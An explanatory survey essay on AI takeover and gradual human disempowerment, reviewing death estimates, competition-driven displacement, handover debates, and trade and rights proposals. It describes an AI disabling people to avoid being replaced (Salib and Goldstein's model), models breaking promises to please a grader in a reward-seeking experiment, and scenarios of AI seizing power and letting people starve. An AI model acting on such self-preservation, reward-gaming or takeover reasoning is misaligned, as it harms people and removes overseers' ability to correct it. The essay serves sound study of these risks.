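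### Whether people would resist

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin expects either few people or nearly everyone to die. If the oceans began to boil, people would resist desperately. They might stop the AI before it became too strong, but otherwise it would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin argues that industry would kill billions by accident only if the AI cared about people just enough to take power without bloodshed, but too little to mind killing billions of them afterwards.

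Levin also argues that societies hold off disaster until their defences fail, and then suffer very heavy losses. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic low until they are overwhelmed, when deaths can rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares this with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard. Very few kill about half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces such a crash. Similarly, machines could run in many climates that would kill every human.

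Levin gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures include futures in which no takeover happens, so his 29 per cent is not comparable with Greenblatt's 25. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 per cent of people to die, against Greenblatt's 50. His 89 per cent follows if the first two groups are the takeovers and about half of humanity dies, on average, in the second:

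(29 + 8 × 0.5) / (29 + 8) = 33/37 ≈ 0.89.

On this reading, almost every future with few deaths is one without a takeover. Greenblatt, however, thinks AIs might take over and kill hardly anyone.

Resistance would matter most while an AI was still vulnerable, and Greenblatt agrees that weaker AIs would probably kill more people. Once an AI had its own robots and power stations, it would have little to fear from people, as Christiano argued, and could move them into shelters before the oceans warmed. Levin's argument is therefore stronger for the takeover than for the industrial growth that follows. Levin and Greenblatt also disagree less about the pattern of deaths than their averages suggest, because Greenblatt's average of 50 per cent combines cases in which everyone dies with cases in which almost nobody does.

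Levin has another objection, which would apply to an AI of any strength. Many estimates assume that a rogue AI would weigh what it would gain and lose by killing people. He observes that when current models defy humans, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so badly damaged its own interests and sparing them would have taken few resources.

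### What today's models show about motive

Some people who work closely with current models think well of their values. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, and an average human would each reach after ideal reflection, but said he would probably pick Claude's. If future AIs were like that, Greenblatt's 85 per cent would be a cautious estimate. Hubinger is still very worried about future models, however.

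One reason for worry is that a model can behave well just to get a high score. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored highly. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will act the same as one whose goal is to score highly, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

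In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and blog posts. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

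The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Early in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 24 per cent of the time. Late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the effect of the model's beliefs about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version also sided with the grader more often on trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

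If an AI's kindness to people worked like the late model's honesty, it would not protect them after a takeover, when nobody would be grading the AI or the AI would control the grading. Højmark and colleagues warn of this kind of failure when oversight is absent or has lost its leverage. Their results come from coding tasks, however, and developers give the models they release safety training. The effect may also not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

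Theory suggests that reward-seeking could grow as developers train on a wider range of tasks. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues set out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings. One such strategy is working out what the grader wants, which can earn reward on any task, unlike skill at one kind of puzzle. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, enough variety in training can likewise make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

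This evidence makes the 85 per cent figure harder to defend but does not refute it. The experiment measured which of two conflicting preferences o3 acted on. Greenblatt's argument requires only that the other preference persist at a strength of about one part in a billion, and no existing test could detect a preference that weak.

### A high risk of takeover within three years

All of these estimates assume that a takeover has happened, and Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, now thinks one could come soon. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, and *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

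Paul Christiano puts the risk of AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he puts the three-year risk close to 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control it.

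These warnings are about takeover, not extinction. Christiano told the audience it was "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they could not keep their environment habitable. Wells ran the report under the line that AI will probably kill most of us, which is a stronger claim than Christiano's. If Christiano still thinks a takeover has an even chance of killing billions, his three-year figure implies roughly a one in four chance that a takeover will happen and kill billions.

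A takeover within three years might also come before machines could sustain themselves, by Cotra's or Lee's forecasts. The AI could then still need people to run the mines and the grid, which would give it a practical reason to keep many of them alive even if it didn't care about them.

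## The view that competition would push people out without anyone intending it

Greenblatt and his critics disagree about whether an AI that had seized power would care enough about people to spare them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could displace people even if no AI seized power and each one did what its owner asked. They argue that governments, markets and the media serve people as well as they do now partly because of votes, laws and consumer choices, and partly because none of these institutions can run without people. They think the second reason is easy to miss because it has always been true.

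### Institutions that need people

The growers, shippers and baristas who supply a cup of coffee are mostly looking after themselves. They serve the drinker because she has money, which she has mainly because somebody needs her work. In the United States, pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If machines did the work, the drinker would lose her pay and, unless someone replaced that income, her influence over what the economy produces.

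Employers would have ordinary reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing, and it works through the night. When they hire people, they must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules, but few such requirements apply to AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that replacement can speed itself up. A student who expects AI to read X-rays in ten years may decide not to train as a radiologist, and a hospital that then can't find radiologists has one more reason to buy the AI.

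They make a similar argument about culture, which they treat as a set of ideas and habits that compete to be passed on. In the past, a belief that ruined its followers tended not to last, because they died out or lost to their neighbours. If AIs wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, such a belief could outlast the people it ruined.

Their example of a pattern that spreads through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies will now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Nobody set out to preserve Sydney, but people did most of the copying. People also noticed that the character was unwanted, and AI companies now adjust their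 products to suppress it.

The third institution is the state, which needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that got its money and force from machines would have less reason to listen to citizens.

### How one loss leads to another

These institutions might keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies can also influence governments, and governments can influence public opinion. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes.

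They also think that fixing a problem in one area can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes automated companies and pays everyone an income. This would support households, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Voters might respond by taking more direct control of the government. Whoever shaped voters' opinions would then have more power over it, and by that time much of this influence might come from AI media and AI companions. The government could regulate those, but then officials would be deciding what voters heard.

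The tobacco case also shows that this kind of harm can be corrected, because many governments eventually restricted the industry. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need to explain why competition would push people out everywhere at once. They argue that in every institution somebody gains by replacing a person with a machine. A manager gets lower costs, a general gets faster weapons, and a lonely person gets a patient companion. They think rules that require human oversight or tax AI revenue would help, but mainly as stopgaps. The more money a rule makes companies give up, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that adopts such rules alone may fall behind others.

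### The production web

The best-known story of how this could end in extinction is in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021). It begins with companies competing to sell software assistants for managers. The assistants analyze a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, including settling staff disputes. Firms that hold back from using it start losing to their competitors.

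The most automated firms negotiate fastest, so they increasingly deal with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property companies, builders and utilities, along with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything if given a site, electricity, raw materials and a few starter 3D printers. Critch calls this group the production web. It can operate without input from any outside company, which engineers would call full closure. Within a few years the firms replace their remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

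For a while people do very well, as the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. Its firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to their own digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Nobody can win a competition case against the firms, because that would require showing harm to consumers, who are better off than ever.

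By the time everyone agrees that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, the firms have well-defended plants that also supply people's basic needs, so they no longer have to appease anyone. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but the machines don't, gradually run out.

Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract the web and their economies boom, so stricter countries relax theirs or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, he soon catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. He concludes that fixing or closing a single company would change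 little as long as competition kept pushing all companies the same way. He would also make the competition less fierce.

The last step of the story depends on misalignment as well as competition. Critch's firms have aims that nobody chose, because their software learned whatever produced good business results early in the boom, though none of the firms plots against anyone. Kulveit and colleagues make the bolder claim that people could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. They quote a later post in which Critch put an extra 50 per cent chance on people gradually ceding control after AGI arrives and dying out as a result. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the 2040s.

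### An economy without customers

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines how an economy could come to produce nothing for people, which sounds like a contradiction because somebody has to want the goods. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother uses one of the cars to drive her child to football practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, one profitable decision at a time. An automated fund buys the shares. The batteries now go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies, and no one with a purpose outside business is left.

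Two companies would be enough to form a closed loop. One makes mining robots out of steel and trades them for more steel, and the other uses the robots to produce that steel. They could cover the universe with steel and robots without any other customers.

Alexander then argues against himself. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every firm ultimately serves people. People also put up the first money, so they should remain the final owners. Nobody wants a steel-and-robot loop, and nobody would pay to start one. He thinks one could arise only by accident, as when two pricing programs reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics cost more than $20 million.

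He also suggests that purposes might drift. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer is slightly off from what the layer below it wants, the top could be a long way off. Suppose each layer passes on 99 per cent of the original purpose. After a hundred layers,

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so a little over a third survives. At 95 per cent a layer, less than one per cent does. The comparison flatters the worry, because a mine that produces the wrong ore loses its buyer, and the buyer's complaint corrects the error at each layer. The correction would fail where the buyer was satisfied and the human at the far end was not. Alexander himself doubted the whole scenario. He expected superintelligence to arrive in a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

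Dan Hendrycks gives a reason why the automated firms might turn selfish in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). As Kulveit and colleagues summarise the paper, he argues that evolutionary pressure tends to favour selfish species, that future AIs will probably be among them, and that human extinction may follow. Selection needs only variety, copying and unequal success. If companies try out many AIs and build the next ones from those that lasted, AIs that are good at holding on to budgets and computers will leave more successors, whatever their makers intended.

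Selection does not always favour selfishness, however. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the friendly ones, and customers who dropped untrustworthy AIs would have a similar effect. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest in an economy like the one Critch describes, where the customers are mostly other machines.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu describe a less exotic version. The cost of automating a task is falling fast, they argue, but the cost of having a person check the result falls slowly because people can't read or think much faster than before. Companies can then profit by using work that nobody has checked, while others bear part of the risk. Beginners also lose the practice that would have made them experts, so fewer people are able to check anything. They call the result a "hollow economy", in which output soars and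 people control less and less of it. They think this can be avoided if checking keeps pace with automation.

### A scenario: priced out of a valley

None of these writers follows a particular group of people out of their homes. The valley below is imaginary, and so are its prices.

A hypothetical region has 100,000 households, a river and good soil. Automated firms there make chips and robots and sell them mostly to other automated firms. The first resource they seek is electricity. A kilowatt-hour earns a chip plant more than a dollar, so the firms offer the local utility 60 cents for power that households buy at 15 cents. At the higher price, the annual bill for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours would rise from $1,500 to $6,000. The regulator could reserve the existing supply for households at the old price and tell the firms to build their own power stations. Instead, it lets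 the price rise, expecting this to attract new supply. New supply does arrive, but the firms buy that as well.

Next the firms need sites near the power lines. They bid $5 million for a hectare that would sell for $1 million as housing land. Homeowners who sell become rich and mostly leave happy, while landlords give their tenants notice to leave. The town council at first refuses to rezone residential land, but it changes its mind after the next town agrees to rezone and collects the taxes.

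Farmland is also converted to solar panels, which earn several times as much as wheat. The shops bring in food from elsewhere, which works as long as people there are still farming. A local ban would only push the firms into a neighbouring area, so preventing this step requires a national limit on converting farmland, and eventually an agreement among countries. The agriculture ministry drafts a limit, but the finance ministry, which by now gets most of its revenue from the firms, has it shelved.

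The remaining farmers own old rights to the river. Chip plants need a lot of very pure water, and the legislature makes the rights tradable so that the water will go to whoever can pay most. The farmers sell their rights. The legislature could instead have given drinking and irrigation priority over industry, no matter how much industry offered to pay.

By now 80,000 households have left. Maintaining the water mains still costs about $40 million a year, so the annual bill for each of the 20,000 remaining households has risen from $400 to $2,000. The school closes, then the clinic, and each closure gives more families a reason to leave. The government could pay for the services however few people used them, but it calculates that moving everyone would be cheaper.

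Some residents accept flats in a distant city. Others stay in a district where the law forbids the firms to buy land. Both groups live on a monthly payment, which parliament has set at a fixed sum of money. If food and rent rise by 10 per cent a year, the payment buys about half as much after seven years. Parliament could have tied it to the price of food, or given every resident shares in the firms.

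No one in this scenario wants the valley empty, and many people get richer. But a public body has the legal power to stop every step, so the scenario depends on a long run of bad decisions as well as high bids. It also depends on incomes lagging behind prices, because households whose incomes kept up could stay. The early steps would be the easiest to stop, since a regulator or a council could do it alone. Stopping the later ones would require countries to act together when the firms were already those countries' main source of revenue.

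### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

The regulator and the council in that scenario still make their own decisions, though they make them badly. Some people in the AI industry expect, and a few hope, that such decisions will pass to AI. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes a view common among AI researchers in San Francisco, called "handover" or "handoverism", in which humanity survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI. An employee of a large AI company told her that this was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed.

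Two weeks later this became a public quarrel. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the software has fewer accidents. Mills also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many things even if they made worse decisions.

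Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will and saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios stood by its report. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's own writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

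Amodei distinguishes AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for a single task, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many. An official might ask an AI to forecast demand for power, then to draft the price rule, then to answer the objections. No single request puts the AI in charge of the government, but after enough of them the official may be signing rules that no one in the office could have written or can judge.

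Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies' disavowals of a handover are sincere but empty. He writes that most of their leaders know people don't want one but have no better plan. The only less harmful alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", as observing that organisations end up bringing powerful AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it", whatever their original goal.

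### Whether anyone would stop it

The quarrel supports one objection to the whole view, that people would notice what was happening and resist, because it shows them noticing early. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community and 77 per cent worried that data centres would raise the cost of electricity. In the imaginary valley, such voters might well have stopped the process at the first step. But opposing a nearby data centre is easier than opposing the industry, and a firm that one town rejects can try another.

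Critch expects people to notice late because the early stages are pleasant. In his fastest scenario, automated organisations build thousands of free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of acting, since people would have to resist through the same governments, markets and media they were losing control of. This explains the later stages better than the present, when voters still choose governments and governments still need their taxes.

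Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, objects to treating this outcome as inevitable. He gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and published it as his personal view under the title *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The title refers to an intuition shared in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society, whether or not anyone thinks this is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his argument that those who hold this view have misjudged the pace. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he argued, they would have predicted far more unemployment and disempowerment than there is. He conceded that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be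 abandoned.

Ball's evidence counts against predictions of early displacement. It is less informative about eventual displacement, because people can keep their jobs while machines do most of each task and lose them only when machines can do the rest. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that AGI will ever lead to a government bureaucracy without people, and they trace the expectation that AI will sweep humanity aside to 1990s science fiction.

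A second objection is that a firm whose AI does what its shareholders want can be as automated and efficient as any other, and can trade with the production web. Its shareholders need air and water, so it is hard to see why they would let the firm destroy either. One answer is that each firm causes only a small part of the damage, so an owner who limits their firm's damage gives up profit and saves almost none of the air.

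Another answer is that considerate firms would lose ground, but how much depends on what their consideration costs them. Suppose two firms start out the same size, and one grows by 20 per cent a year while the other protects the human habitat and grows by 19. After fifty years the considerate firm still has about 40 per cent of their combined business, because

1 / (1 + (1.20/1.19)⁵⁰) ≈ 0.40.

If protecting people cut its growth to 10 per cent, it would have little more than one per cent. Greenblatt and Christiano's estimates suggest that the burden would be tiny for a civilisation heading into space. It could be much greater for firms competing over land and power on Earth, in which case the valley would empty. Owners could avoid the problem by supporting a law that bound them all equally. But the valley's owners sold at excellent prices and moved away, and tenants most needed such a law.

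The remaining objection is that well-aligned AIs would warn people, and they probably would if asked. An honest AI advising the legislature could have said that tradable water rights would drain the valley's farms. A warning would be most useful to people like Critch's board members, who don't know what their companies are doing. It would be less useful to the council, which understood the consequences but feared losing the taxes to the next town. Warnings can also take decades to work, as doctors' warnings about smoking did.

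Besides warning people, AIs could argue for their interests. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would do this as fast as machines do business. These delegates might help rival towns or countries reach agreements they could not reach on their own, but they would have to keep up with AIs working for the other side. The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people remain in control. Mowshowitz notes that this would require a limit on how fast AI advances, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

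## The view that trade, ownership and law would keep people safe

In the imaginary valley, the homeowners who sold to the machine firms did very well and the tenants lost their homes. Optimists expect most people to end up more like the homeowners. They argue that people could live safely beside machines that outdo them at everything, as long as people had work or property to trade and courts enforced their agreements. This would not require the machines to care about people, so the view appeals to anyone who doubts that developers can make them care.

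### Paid work for the worse worker

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post by the economist Noah Smith in his newsletter Noahpinion, explains why people might still be hired for jobs that machines do better. Smith republished it with clarifications in 2026. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time he could spend making deals. The secretary gives up much less by typing, and so has what economists call a comparative advantage in it. Even a person who is worse than everyone else at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

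Smith applies this to AI with an invented example. A certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor can produce $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer, so using it for the appointment would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000. It therefore makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value as the human doctor in the appointment.

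The human keeps the job only because there isn't enough AI to do both. For this to hold, Smith says, something must limit the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. He thinks computing power could be that limit, since human brains and muscles don't use any.

A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Treat the dollar figures as what an appointment is worth to the patient, and let *c* be the price of the computing and *w* the human doctor's fee. The patient gains 1,000 − *c* from seeing the AI and 200 − *w* from seeing the human, so the human gets the work only if

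*w* < *c* − 800.

She also can't charge more than the $200 that her help is worth. While the computing costs $2,000, the AI is too expensive to use as a doctor, and she can charge up to $200. If the price of computing falls to $900, she must charge less than $100, and at $800 she couldn't get the work even by offering to do it for free.

Readers often tell Smith that computing will become very cheap. He replies that abundant AI would make society richer, and that richer people would want more of whatever AI does best, which would keep raising the cost of using AI for anything else. His reply shows that AI would always have something better to do than its least valuable job. But it doesn't show that computing would stay expensive enough to leave people a good wage, because high prices also give manufacturers a reason to make more chips.

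Chips are hard to make. Smith cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Since energy prices have not changed much, he infers that something other than energy limits production. In a self-sufficient machine economy, however, robots would build the chip factories, so the limit on chip production that protects human wages might weaken just as people came to rely on it.

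If energy became the main limit instead, comparative advantage would no longer help, because people need energy too. The owners of AI might bid so much for energy that other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith compares this with the Colorado River, where agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. In his 2026 clarification, he writes that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy people need, rather than their jobs. He favours laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the hard cap on data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He expects most governments to act before people starve, although the valley's regulator could have acted and instead let the price of electricity rise.

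Comparative advantage also determines who should do a job, not what the job pays. A person could be the most sensible choice for a task and still earn too little to live on. Many people already work full days and cannot afford a healthy diet. Machines replaced horses even though, as Smith acknowledges, horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. Even well-paid work might not last long enough to build a career on. Smith imagines AI taking over doctors' work and people returning to it a decade later, by which time the medical schools would have declined.

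### Ants and mosquitoes

The theory of comparative advantage assumes that two parties who don't trade will leave each other alone. It shows that trading is better than not trading, but it doesn't compare trade with robbery, which might benefit the stronger party more. Sceptics often make this point by saying that people don't trade with ants.

Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, replies that people would trade with ants if they could talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, look for leaks behind walls, keep pests off crops and leave the kitchen when asked. She estimates that a colony of a million ants, each eating about 2 milligrams a day, needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raises this to $5 in case the ants want more than bare subsistence. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could clear the crumbs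 from a small cafeteria every day for that money. A person charges around $35 an hour for light cleaning.

Nobody could get this service by force, since killing the ants would yield only their dirt and a few crumbs. Grace thinks the deal fails because people can't tell ants what they want, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle.

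The example of mosquitoes suggests the same conclusion. People and mosquitoes would both gain if people supplied stored animal blood and mosquitoes stopped biting. But people may soon be able to wipe mosquitoes out, and if that became cheap, many would rather pay for it once than supply blood every year, even if mosquitoes could sign a contract. An AI deciding whether to pay people or remove them could make the same comparison.

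Grace concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us, because ants can do many things that we can't. She argues that even an unskilled creature has something to offer, because it can move out of the way and save others the trouble of killing it. People could live on payments for moving only while they had somewhere else to go and while paying them was cheaper than forcing them out. Her argument refutes the claim that a great difference in power makes trade impossible, but people would still need something to sell. Once their work was worth little, most of them would have to sell property.

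### Living on what people own

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, have replied that everybody in an economy run by machines could live as retired people already do, on savings, rents and pensions. People who owned land, businesses or shares could live on the returns or exchange what they owned for what the machines made. They would be much weaker than the machines, but every individual is already much weaker than the rest of society put together. Most people don't live in fear that everyone else will rob them, because the law protects them.

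As long as people own the AIs, whatever the AIs earn belongs to people. Smith's argument about wages assumes that people own them, but he worries that this could change, since AIs might one day demand to own themselves. They could then save more than people do, because people have to spend much of their income on living.

As an illustration, let people start with 99 per cent of all wealth and AIs with 1 per cent. If people's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year after they have paid for what they consume, and AIs' wealth grows by 20 per cent, people's share after fifty years is

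(0.99 × 1.05⁵⁰) / (0.99 × 1.05⁵⁰ + 0.01 × 1.20⁵⁰) ≈ 0.11.

People are then more than eleven times richer than at the start but own only a ninth of everything. They could buy far more of anything factories can make in larger numbers, but would do less well at an auction for land, where the result depends on how much the other bidders have.

The average also obscures the fact that some people, such as the valley's tenants, own nothing. They would need public payments or a share in the machines, and would have to get these from governments or owners who no longer needed their work. Ownership therefore protects people in general only if it becomes widespread, preferably while workers can still bargain for it.

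### A law that machines would need too

Property protects people only if the machines respect it. *The case for AI property rights* argues that AIs would have more reason to do so if they owned property too. An AI with no legal standing has nothing to lose from a revolution, while one with wages and savings could lose both, along with its trading partners. Even a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, could take a job, invest its pay and buy paperclips. The essay accepts that some goals would lead an AI to rebel whatever rights it had.

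In 2009, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argued for relying on law. He had just attended a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson thought it was more important that very capable robots be law-abiding enough to respect property. He thought people should judge robots the way they judge a foreign country to retire to. They look for company they like, low prices and safety from theft, and don't usually study surveys of the inhabitants' values.

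He added the condition that the robots should keep the peace with people by the same law they used among themselves. Machines that invested in mines and power stations would need some assurance that other machines would not seize them. If the strongest took human property whenever it was convenient, weaker machines might fear losing their own. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it would have particular reason to want a law that protected the obsolete.

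But machines could keep laws that protected only machines. Courts in the slaveholding American South upheld planters' property rights while treating enslaved people as property. Planters did not fear that they would be enslaved next, because everybody knew whom the law excluded. Machines could tell humans from AIs at least as easily.

Mixed ownership would make it harder to exclude people. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies and owed each other money, cancelling every human claim would also hurt AIs that had lent to people or relied on them as investors. The retirement Hanson describes for people would be much safer if human and machine property were thoroughly mixed than if people's only claim was a monthly payment that nobody else depended on.

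### When peace would pay better than attack

Current law gives AIs no property to protect and lets the companies that own them switch them off or retrain them at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this pushes people and misaligned AIs towards war. They reason that a company will want to replace an AI whose aims differ from its own. The AI will therefore want to disable people before they can replace it, and people who foresee this will want to act first.

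They model the conflict as a game between two players, humans and AIs. Each can either leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The payoffs below list the AIs' score first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs score 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs score 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are illustrative, and any others ranked in the same order would give the same result.

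Threatening the AIs with punishment would not change their choice, because they already expect people to shut them down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right transfers value from people to AIs. To keep the peace while people put AIs to work, it would have to leave the AIs more than 1,000, so that they don't attack, and people more than 3,000, so that they have a reason to make the AIs work for them. That is possible with 5,000 to divide, but if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no division would meet both conditions. A treaty against attacking would be no better, since a side that broke it and won could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue.

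They propose giving AIs some of the rights that companies have, to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. A court can enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, which looks trivial beside 5,000, but the two sides can go on trading for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001. The choice then looks like this:

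| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Peace is now the best outcome for both people and AIs, but a side that expects the other to attack would still do better to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting AIs rights early, while people could still force them to work, would convince AIs that people meant to trade.

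Their payoffs can be used to work out how convinced each side would have to be. Let *V* be the total value of trade to one side and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice if

*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

When *V* is 5,001, each side has to be 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade, but a 17 per cent chance is enough when *V* is 10,000. The gains from trade therefore have to be well above the bare minimum before nervous players will risk it.

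An impatient AI might never value future trade that highly. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less, and write that including it would generally just require more exchanges. This is true only if the discounting is mild. If each exchange is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. With one exchange a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would always do better by attacking a peaceful partner. The exact threshold depends on invented payoffs, but an impatient enough AI would break the peace in any version of the model.

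Trade must also have no foreseeable end. If both sides knew which exchange would be the last, each would have a reason to attack then. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein think that people might have something to sell for a very long time. Their example is an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers, but it would rather use its chips to find primes and pay people to do the maintenance. If it were short of energy instead of chips, they concede, it would do better to seize the world's power stations and let people "starve in the dark". They also concede that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to defeat humanity while losing almost nothing.

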